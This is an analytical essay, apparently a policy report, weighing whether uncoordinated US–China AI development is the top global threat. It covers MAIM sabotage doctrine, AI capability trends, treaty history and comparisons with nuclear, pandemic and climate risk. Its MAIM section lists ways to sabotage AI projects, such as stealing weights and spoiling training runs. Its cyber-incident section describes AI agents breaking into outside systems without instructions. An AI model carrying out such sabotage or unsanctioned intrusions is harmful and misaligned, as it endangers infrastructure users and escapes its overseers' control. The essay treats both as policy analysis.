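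Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so the United States and China each have reason to worry about the other controlling production. China would probably gain little by capturing the factories, since they rely on specialised foreign equipment, some of it from the Dutch company ASML. It could gain more by stopping production, because the United States uses far more of these chips than China does. Export controls widen this gap, since they already deny China many of the chips it would otherwise lose in a war. But a halt would also damage China's economy, and no Chinese official appears to have given chips as a reason to attack.

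Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more advanced chips at home. This would make a war over Taiwan less damaging to American AI, but it might also make Washington less willing to defend the island, and Beijing might notice that change.

Nuclear deterrence protects a nuclear power's own cities and government much better than it protects territory the power might not risk those cities to defend, so Fearon's argument about deterrence is least reassuring in conflicts over such territory. In his example, better AI targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. The United States could respond by dispersing and hiding its missiles, but it would have to do so in time.

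A war over Taiwan would certainly have cascading effects. Advanced chip factories take years to build, so other countries couldn't quickly replace Taiwan's output. Mueller adds that either power might attack the other's AI industry during such a war, even if AI played no part in causing it. Taiwan therefore meets the test of a trigger and a shock that the world can't easily absorb. It is less clear how much the AI race adds to the chance of this war, which people feared long before the race began.

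### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that states can prevent an attempt at domination by threatening to sabotage it. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. If one state rushed to build superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so they would disable the project before it was finished. A state that expects this should be deterred from trying.

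The table below lists the levels of the threat, with examples, from *Superintelligence Strategy*. The last column adds a rough judgement of what the victim would learn.

| Step | Examples | Would the victim know? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages | Probably not |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often | Perhaps not |
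| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, attacking a data centre's power supply | Yes, though perhaps not who did it |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant | Yes |
| Wider hostilities | Striking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI | Yes |

Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, since hacking is easier. They consider defence impractical. Putting a large data centre deep underground could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and take three to five times as long as building one on the surface, and spies could still get in.

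MAIM has demanding conditions, however. Each state must know that its rivals are ready to sabotage it and how far they might go. Rivals must be able to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary services. Governments should agree to leave data centres unfortified, put them far from cities, and keep large numbers of chips away from extremists. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report whether a site obeys the rules but don't reveal its secrets. They say that MAIM already exists by default, but most of these conditions are shared rules that the United States and China haven't agreed on.

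Critics doubt that states could see the danger in time. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that any plan to stop dangerous AI by force assumes there is a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent smarter-than-human systems. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show which model it is training. Brundage doubts that external signs alone will even distinguish civilian from military use.

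One objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, which Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney wrote in April 2025, is that powerful states may lack the foresight to take aggressive measures against a rival that is racing. Abecassis makes the same objection. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* disagrees and predicts that national security officials will understand the stakes. China's dismissive response in Geneva in 2024 supports the critics. The United States and China have since agreed to a dialogue, but that is a much smaller step than sabotaging a superpower's most valuable industry.

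It is also hard to decide what counts as crossing the line. A nuclear test is a single, visible event, while a developer can approach superintelligence through many ordinary improvements. A state that strikes early may attack a harmless project, but if it waits for certainty, it may be too late. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call setting escalation thresholds a "wicked" problem, meaning that it has no clear test of success and each attempted solution can create new difficulties.

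The covert steps are attractive because the victim may not notice them, but a threat deters only if the victim knows about it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the unpredictability of training would hide some attacks. The same unpredictability could also make ordinary failures look like attacks. A firm whose model performed badly for technical reasons might blame China, and Washington might retaliate for sabotage that never happened.

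Losing a training run is also not comparable to nuclear destruction. A state can start another run, so trying to build superintelligence may still be worthwhile even if sabotage is likely. To strengthen the threat, rivals would have to hit more data centres or other targets, and each addition would increase the risk of war. Mueller points out that some attacks on AI would cost very little, so even a small chance of success could make them tempting. A state would also find it difficult to credibly threaten retaliation for a limited or deniable attack.

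Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of this debate, describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a forecast that countries will use cyberattacks or even physical strikes to stop their rivals. If that forecast is right, an AI race is already likely to cause attacks between great powers, and those attacks are the mechanism that is supposed to keep everyone safe. Critics think such attacks are less likely, but if they are right, nothing stops a state that decides to race.

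### From a hacked system to a political crisis

An AI incident could set off a chain of crises without any military decision. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a payment processor and damages some records, leaving people in several countries unable to use their cards. This happens during a dispute over Taiwan, and the agent's traffic passes through servers in China. American officials have to explain the failure before investigators know its cause. They blame the Chinese government, which knows nothing about the incident and takes the accusation as a pretext for escalation.

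| Step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into outside systems without instructions | Has happened several times |
| The victim doesn't know at first who was responsible | Has happened |
| A cyberattack interrupts payments | Has happened, without frontier AI |
| Officials suspect the wrong country | Has happened, without AI |
| An AI agent interrupts payments by accident | Conjecture |
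| A government retaliates against the wrong country | Conjecture |
| The retaliation leads to war | Conjecture |

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, hackers entered American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the hackers turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who helped them. Investigators found them before anyone retaliated. The NotPetya cyberattack of June 2017 began in Ukrainian accounting software, disrupted banks and cash machines in Ukraine, and then spread around the world, disabling computers at companies including the shipping firm Maersk. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. Western governments blamed the Russian military and imposed sanctions, but didn't respond with force.

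AI could make such events more common and harder to explain. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to make attackers harder to trace. They think this could tempt governments to attack if they believed they could avoid blame, and could lead to escalation between great powers. They also warn that hackers could switch large numbers of digital thermostats on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that destroy transformers that take years to replace. They add that much of the software in power and water systems goes unpatched for years because operators can't easily shut it down.

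A single break-in is unlikely to lead to mistaken retaliation, but the risk grows with the number of break-ins. Suppose, with invented figures, that one break-in in 100 interrupts something important, officials blame the wrong country in one of every 20 such cases, and one in 50 of those mistakes leads to retaliation. One break-in in 100,000 would then lead to mistaken retaliation. The yearly risk would be about 0.1% with 100 break-ins a year and nearly 10% with 10,000. The true figures could be much lower, and they would probably rise during an international crisis, when officials are quicker to suspect a rival.

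Financial systems can absorb a good deal of disruption. Banks keep backup records, central banks can lend to those that run short of money, and people can use cash for a while. Political systems may be less resilient if the public doesn't believe the official explanation. Fearon expects AI to make propaganda better at spreading distrust and to weaken governments' ability to organise a common response. He considers such subversion, together with wider access to weapons of mass destruction, a greater danger than a sudden military advantage for one side.

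A quick and credible admission can stop the chain early. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting banks and hospitals. The company said within hours that it had caused the problem and that there had been no attack, so governments had no reason to blame one another. Washington and Beijing could use their planned incident channel to send the same kind of message, but a delay like OpenAI's in the Medicare case would be far too long if they were deciding whether to retaliate.

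## Whether delay makes the danger worse

Delay makes the danger from uncoordinated AI development worse, rather than just prolonging it, if the yearly risk rises as systems become more capable, if someone takes an irreversible step, or if the two powers find it harder to agree. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and figures on the speed of AI progress are mainly relevant to the first.

### How fast AI systems are improving

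METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320. The estimated pace of growth depends on where the trend line starts.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
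| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Most later estimates are close to four months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave 4 to 4.5 months. The UK AI Security Institute's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave 4.2 months for METR's stricter 80% horizon. The Institute also found that recent models were above the earlier trend on its own hacking tasks.

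If task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. Diplomats who met once a year would face a very different technology each time. Task length would grow by about 41% even in the two months that Washington and Beijing planned to leave between their September and November rounds.

These measurements are least certain for the best models. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. The plausible range for Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Changes to the test, mostly to its tasks, raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%.

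The tasks also have answers that a computer can check. In November METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task was to design new tests for AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

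The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number, gives a similar pace. Epoch estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 since August 2025, according to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Scores have risen about five points with each doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months. This only weakly confirms the pace, because both measures rely on benchmarks.

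In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses the companies' own data to calculate that models doing real work succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times as fast.

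Naam's figures are better evidence about how capable models are than about how quickly they are improving. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved, so these rates don't measure progress on a fixed test.

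### AI doing AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time itself could shorten, and each month of delay would do more harm than the one before. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed 11 weeks of work with the company's data and staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as concluding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the extra speed.

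Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public case rests largely on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, which rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. The Chinese news site ifeng.com reports that the acceleration could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

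The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that more spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it. Both could be right, because companies can also spend more on hiring and experiments.

So far AI mostly assists human researchers. OpenAI's agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI's staff credit people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Progress could still speed up a lot before AI replaces researchers, and governments might notice late. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue for one jump rather than a lasting acceleration. Including unreleased models makes the case for an acceleration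 much clearer.

### Why eightfold longer tasks do not mean eightfold risk

The speed of AI progress only partly determines how quickly the risks increase. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that speed does determine this, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Tasks do not get harder for AI at a steady rate as the time they take people increases. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that those taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the length of tasks AI can complete from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

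The effect on risk also depends on how much work a harmful project takes. Suppose a model works without help, every hour is equally likely to contain a mistake that ruins the project, and the length of task the model can complete half the time rises from five hours to 40.

| Work the project needs | Chance of success at a 5-hour horizon | At a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87% | 98% |
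| 40 hours | 0.4% | 50% |
| 400 hours | Practically zero | 0.1% |

The same eightfold improvement barely changes the first project, makes the second 128 times as likely to succeed and leaves the third improbable. Risk can therefore stay low for years and then rise suddenly. Forecasters also have trouble telling which milestones matter. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they didn't know which time horizon, if any, would let a company do without human programmers.

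A model's ability is also only one part of the risk it poses. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

The yearly risk will probably rise as long as capability grows faster than safeguards, but nobody has measured by how much.

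### Steps that nobody can reverse

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest irreversible step. A year's delay matters here if developers publish a dangerous model during that year. Most published models will be harmless, so the loss depends on a few releases.

A permanent lead would be a much larger loss. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sets out the argument that once AI does most of the research, the best system determines the pace, and any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. If China is 6.5 months behind and the length of tasks AI models can handle doubles every four months, American models can handle tasks about three times as long as Chinese models can. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lag would matter more, because American models could handle tasks about 9.5 times as long.

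The calculation assumes that the follower repeats the leader's path at the same speed. Chinese firms have stayed close partly by learning from American models, so the lead would last only if such learning became much harder. That might happen if American firms kept their best systems to themselves. There is no sign yet that either country has a lead the other can't close.

Developers could also lose more from a later pause if they come to depend more on AI. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Answers about a hypothetical trade are weak evidence of how people would behave, but these suggest that developers already think they would lose a good deal without AI.

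### How long past agreements took

If the risk is rising, it matters how long an agreement takes. Three past cases give a rough idea.

| Agreement | Early proposal | Signed | In force or in use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline | 1960 | June 1963 | August 1963 | About 3.5 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | About 11.5 years |
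| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | April 1983 | September 1987 | January 1989 | Nearly 6 years |

Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, began campaigning for the hotline in 1960, but little happened until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. During the crisis, Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader. The hotline was working ten months after the crisis. It needed only cables, teleprinters and operators, and neither side had to give up any weapons.

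The Non-Proliferation Treaty took much longer because it asked most countries to give up nuclear weapons permanently. Ireland first proposed the idea at the United Nations. The Soviet Union then objected to American plans to share control of nuclear weapons with West Germany and other allies, while countries without nuclear weapons wanted a promise of disarmament in return and argued over inspections. China's first nuclear test in 1964 made the negotiations more urgent, and the United States removed a major obstacle when it backed away from its sharing plans.

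The Montreal Protocol limited the chemicals, mainly CFCs, that destroy the ozone layer. Chemists warned of the danger in 1974, and Nordic governments proposed international controls in 1983. European producers resisted deep cuts. Talks moved faster after British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 and the largest American producer, DuPont, accepted international limits in 1986. Few companies made the chemicals, and substitutes looked feasible.

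In all three cases a visible shock made agreement easier. The same happened in 2026, when alarm about Claude Mythos Preview helped revive the US–China talks. This suggests that delay doesn't always make agreement harder. But some of the damage may already be done by the time a shock comes. France and China both tested nuclear weapons between Ireland's proposal and the signing of the treaty, which therefore recognised five nuclear powers instead of three. CFCs released before the protocol will stay in the air for decades.

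Some obstacles to agreement may also grow with time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals who are already far above the safety threshold have less reason to slow down. If advanced AI stops depending on large data centres, inspectors will have less to look for. These are predictions, however, and diplomacy in 2026 has so far moved towards agreement.

The United States and China first agreed to discuss AI risks in November 2023, and nearly three years passed before they announced an incident channel. The hotline took about as long in total, although the AI channel may not be working yet.

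### The case for waiting

Rules written early may fit the wrong technology. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by "perplexity", a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same on OpenAI's graph, though nearly three years separate them. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training. A treaty that capped perplexity in 2023 would have left nearly all of that progress unrestricted.

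Evidence is also improving quickly, and confident forecasts go out of date. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had been only somewhat faster than before, without the large jumps some people had expected. Early in 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that AI would reach a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model had reached about 12 hours, as she admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. A government that had written rules to fit either forecast would soon have wanted to change them.

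The larger disagreements span decades. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a system so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give it up. In August, the group's most bullish forecaster had given a 50% chance that such a system would arrive before 2029.

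The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed in spring 2026, gives median dates for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with a record of accurate forecasts, assuming it arrives this century. Under the panel's definition, AGI must outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could take over its own research years before meeting that standard. The panel also answered before METR's report on Anthropic, and the Institute thinks its median expert is probably underestimating progress. Even so, differences in definition and survey date are unlikely to explain a gap of over 20 years.

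Small differences in assumptions can explain much of it. Suppose the next doubling of task length takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10% more time than the one before, the same time, or 10% less.

| Each doubling takes | Growth after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 6.7 times | 30 times | About 100 times |
| The same time | 8 times | 64 times | 512 times |
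| 10% less | 10 times | 415 times | Nearly 4 million times |

After a year, these paths would be hard to tell apart with measurements as rough as METR's, but after three years they would differ greatly. The last path would reach infinity after 40 months, so something would have to slow it down before then, and forecasters disagree about what and when. Even the people who worry most about AI mostly think extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

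### When an early start helps

Supporters of early action reply that the means of checking an agreement take years to build, whichever forecast is right. The nuclear case supports them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had existed for 13 years when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. Even so, its inspectors discovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, and the agency did not adopt a stronger inspection model until 1997.

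This reply is weaker than it appears. Suppose a system of checks takes five years to build, and governments can start in 2027 or wait until 2032.

| Dangerous systems arrive in | Start in 2027 | Start in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Too late | Too late |
| 2034 | Ready | Too late |
| 2050 | Ready | Ready |

Waiting makes a difference only in the middle row. If the AI Futures Project is right, the checks come too late in either case, unless the powers slow development first. If the forecasting panel's median is right, governments can wait five years and still be ready. In general, if *T* is the time until dangerous systems arrive, *L* the time needed to build the checks and *D* the delay, then

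added chance of being unprepared = Pr(*L* < *T* ≤ *L* + *D*)

Someone who sees a 20% chance that such systems will arrive between 2032 and 2037 should expect a five-year delay to add 20 percentage points to the chance of being unprepared, or four points a year. A government that can't tell which group of forecasters to believe has little basis for ruling those years out. Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 may allow, or if it fails when the critical events come later.

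The worry about writing the wrong rules applies mainly to what a limit should restrict. Governments can train inspectors, agree on how to report incidents and develop ways to count chips before they decide that. They can also write rules that they expect to revise. The Montreal Protocol at first required its members only to cut the main CFCs by half, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out.

Only some measures therefore meet the criterion of urgency. There is a good case for starting work on inspection and reporting now, because the work takes a long time and its burden is small compared with the possible loss. The case is weaker for a detailed permanent cap on capability, which might fit the technology badly within a year. A temporary slowdown would be urgent mainly if forecasts of short timelines are right, since it may then be the only way to have inspection and reporting ready in time.

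## How the threat compares with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change

Calling uncoordinated AI development the primary threat to global security places it above dangers that have worried governments for much longer. Several organisations rank or compare global threats, but none lists uncoordinated AI development as such, so their results need some interpretation before they can support or weaken Willis's conclusion.

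### The World Economic Forum's survey

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in January, contains the best-known ranking of global risks. In August and September 2025 the Forum surveyed over 1,300 people, of whom 38% worked in business and 24% in academia. Most of the others came from civil society, governments and international organisations. Respondents rated 33 risks for the next two years and the next ten years.

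| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1 | 19 |
| Extreme weather events | 4 | 1 |
| State-based armed conflict | 5 | 12 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 24 | 3 |
| Infectious diseases | 27 | 22 |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28 | 20 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |

AI climbs further between the two lists than any other risk. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents either saw its dangers as distant or counted them under more immediate headings, such as armed conflict or disinformation. "Geoeconomic confrontation" covers the use of trade, investment and supply chains as weapons. Elsner (2026) writes in *These are the top 10 risks in 2026* that this could grow into a full economic war with blockaded ports.

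The ranking uses a severity score. According to the World Economic Forum, respondents rated a risk's "likely impact" on people, the economy or environmental resources from 1 to 7, and the Forum took a simple average. Respondents did not have to give probabilities, but they probably considered likelihood, each in their own way, so the average mixes likelihood with severity. If they had rated only the harm an event would do if it happened, nuclear weapons could hardly have ranked below pollution (9th) and inflation (21st).

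In a separate question, respondents chose the single risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. Geoeconomic confrontation got 18% of the votes, armed conflict 14% and AI 4%. These vote shares don't measure the probability of an AI crisis.

Competition over AI was not among the 33 risks, but the closest evidence counts somewhat against Willis. Respondents expected only geoeconomic confrontation to become less severe over the decade, while AI's score rose steeply. They seem to have expected AI to become more dangerous even if rivalry eased. Only 14% expected competition between two superpowers to shape the world in ten years' time, while 68% expected several powers to contest the rules.

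The World Economic Forum's own analysis is closer to Willis's. Its chapter on AI describes major powers hurrying to put AI into their armed forces because each fears falling behind, which encourages them to deploy systems before testing them properly. It compares the cooperation needed to the cooperation behind nuclear and biological safeguards. The survey ended months before Claude Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face breach, so a new one might rank AI higher among two-year risks.

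### American intelligence and the Doomsday Clock

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2026), completed in March, looks mainly one year ahead and covers only threats to the United States. Its top concerns at home are organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers and weapons of mass destruction. AI appears later under its own heading. The Defense One headline *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) is somewhat misleading, since AI isn't among the top concerns and the assessment has no numbered ranking.

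The agencies treat AI competition as a security problem mostly because the United States could lose. They regard leadership in AI as a first-mover advantage and expect China to try to take the lead by 2030. They also want humans to keep control of the machines and warn that the risks of autonomy need attention before wide deployment. A reader could still conclude that the United States should go faster, which is nearly the opposite of what Willis wants.

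The assessment has no heading for climate change or pandemics, though it mentions extreme weather as an indirect cause of migration. The 2025 edition was the first in over a decade to leave out climate and the environment, a change that Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* (2025) attributes to the Trump administration's priorities. The Center for Climate & Security (2026) argues that other countries now need to make their own assessments, as Germany did in 2024. The omission probably reflects what the US government wants its agencies to study, so it is poor evidence of how dangerous climate change is.

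The Doomsday Clock covers nuclear war, climate change, biological threats and AI together. In January 2026 a board of specialists moved it from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest it has ever been, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). The clock is a symbol of how close the world is to catastrophe, and its seconds cannot be converted into a probability. The board also does not rank these threats against one another.

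The board blames a "winner-takes-all great power competition" for weakening cooperation against all four dangers. This supports the idea that rivalry is a risk factor, but the rivalry it describes is much broader than a contest over AI. On AI, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) concentrates on nuclear command systems and false information, and criticises major powers for putting innovation before safety. It does not discuss loss of control, which is central to Rendall and colleagues' argument.

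### Forecasts of catastrophe

Actual probabilities are harder to find. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. They estimated the chance that various causes would kill at least 10% of humanity within five years ("catastrophe") or nearly everyone ("extinction") by 2100. These are the median answers:

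| Cause | Catastrophe, experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Extinction, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogen | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |

The experts and the superforecasters both ranked AI first for extinction. For catastrophe, the experts again ranked AI first, but the superforecasters ranked nuclear war first. Months of argument between the groups did little to narrow their differences.

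Each expert figure comes from specialists in that field, and people who choose to study a danger tend to be those who worry about it. The superforecasters' figures are easier to compare because the same people answered about every cause. But they knew less about AI than the experts did, and they predicted its progress less accurately. Their median date for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, while the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Faster progress doesn't necessarily mean more danger, but the estimates from 2022 now look dated.

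The forecasts cover AI capability in general, and nobody has measured how much of the risk comes from uncoordinated development. One can still ask how large that share would have to be for uncoordinated development to pose a greater risk than nuclear war.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | More than 67% of the AI risk | Impossible |
| Extinction | More than 18% | More than 19% |

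By the experts' figures, uncoordinated AI is more likely than nuclear war to cause a catastrophe only if it accounts for over two thirds of the danger from AI (8 ÷ 12). By the superforecasters' figures, it is less likely whatever its share, because they gave nuclear war a higher probability than all AI catastrophes combined. For extinction, about a fifth of the AI risk would be enough to overtake nuclear war by either group's figures, though by the experts' figures it would take a third to overtake engineered pathogens as well.

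### The four threats side by side

The table compares the threats on five criteria. "Judgement" marks cells for which there is no direct measurement, model or survey of forecasters.

| | Uncoordinated AI development | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Possibly everyone; little serious harm so far (judgement) | Billions could starve after a large war (model) | Possibly everyone (judgement) | Everyone, unequally (measured) |
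| Probability | An unknown share of a 2–12% chance of catastrophe by 2100 (judgement) | 4–8% by 2100 (forecast) | About 1–3% by 2100 (forecast) | Harm is certain; no comparable figure for catastrophe |
| Cascades | Possible links to war, disease and cyberattacks (judgement) | Failed harvests, famine, collapse of trade (model) | Overloaded hospitals, closed schools, recession (measured for Covid-19) | Damaged infrastructure, food shortages, migration (partly measured) |
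| Urgency | Probably rising fast (judgement) | Probably rising (judgement) | Probably rising (judgement) | Nearly 0.02°C of lasting warming per year of delay (calculated) |
| Existing rules | Almost none between the two powers | Treaties and inspections, with large gaps | A ban without inspectors | A treaty under which countries set their own targets |

Of these threats, nuclear war has the strongest evidence that it could cause harm on an enormous scale. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that soot from burning cities could block enough sunlight to starve over two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and over five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Some other modellers expect much less soot to reach the upper atmosphere, but the direct effects of a war between the United States and Russia would still kill a great many people.

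Covid-19 is the nearest guide to what an engineered pandemic could do. The World Health Organization linked it to about 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021, and the world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020. A pathogen designed to spread and kill could do far more damage, but no such outbreak has happened. Climate change is already doing harm. According to the Bulletin's board, Europe had more than 60,000 heat-related deaths a year in three of the past four years. The evidence is weakest for AI, because the argument that it could cause global harm depends on systems that don't exist yet and attacks that haven't happened.

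AI's position in the cascades row depends on its links to the threats in the other columns. Another Forecasting Research Institute study, from 2025, provides estimates for the link to pandemics. The median biology or biosecurity expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The extra 1.2 percentage points count as both AI risk and pandemic risk, so the two columns overlap. It is also unclear how much of the increase shared rules would remove.

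The comparison in the urgency row is closer than supporters of Willis might expect, because the yearly risk of nuclear war is probably rising too. The U.S. Intelligence Community expects the number of missiles able to strike the United States to rise from over 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, although that count includes missiles with conventional warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026.

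Climate change has the most precise figure. The UN's climate panel estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so

warming per year of delay = 0.45 × 40/1,000 = 0.018°C

and much of that warming will last for centuries. The danger from AI may be growing much faster, but nobody has a comparable figure for it.

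The last row supports Willis's view most clearly. Nuclear weapons have the Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspectors, although the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that countries with nuclear weapons failed to discuss arms control in 2025. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own climate target, and the United States has left it. Still, AI isn't the only new technology without rules. *The biosecurity outlook* (2026), also from the Bulletin, warns about "mirror life", microbes that scientists could build from mirror images of natural molecules. They might escape the normal limits on growth and spread through every ecosystem, and there is no international plan to prevent them.

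### How time and worst cases change the order

Over the next two years, nuclear war ranks above AI as a threat. Nuclear weapons are ready to use, while an AI catastrophe would probably require more capable systems than today's or someone with a rare combination of skill and malice. Climate change will certainly kill people in that time, but its worst effects will come later. Over ten years the ranking is less clear, because a forecaster who expects AI to automate AI research by 2029 will attribute much more of the decade's risk to AI than one who expects AGI in 2050.

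Over the rest of the century, the order depends on how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe that people survive. Give a survivable catastrophe a weight of 1 and extinction a weight of *k*. On the superforecasters' figures, the total for AI is larger than the total for nuclear war when

(2.13 − 0.38) + 0.38*k* > (4 − 0.074) + 0.074*k*

which means *k* has to be above about 7. Someone who counts only people alive at the time might accept that. Killing everyone is ten times as bad as killing 10% of humanity, but only five times as bad as killing 20%, so the answer depends on how deadly the survivable catastrophes would be. Someone who also counts future generations, as Bostrom does, would choose an enormous *k* and put AI first without hesitation.

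That calculation attributes all of the AI risk to uncoordinated development. If uncoordinated development accounts for only half of the risk, *k* must be above about 26. If it accounts for less than 19%, no value of *k* is large enough. A person can care about extinction above everything else and still rank uncoordinated development below nuclear war if they think most of the danger from AI would remain even if the powers cooperated.

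### The case for first place and the case for a lower one

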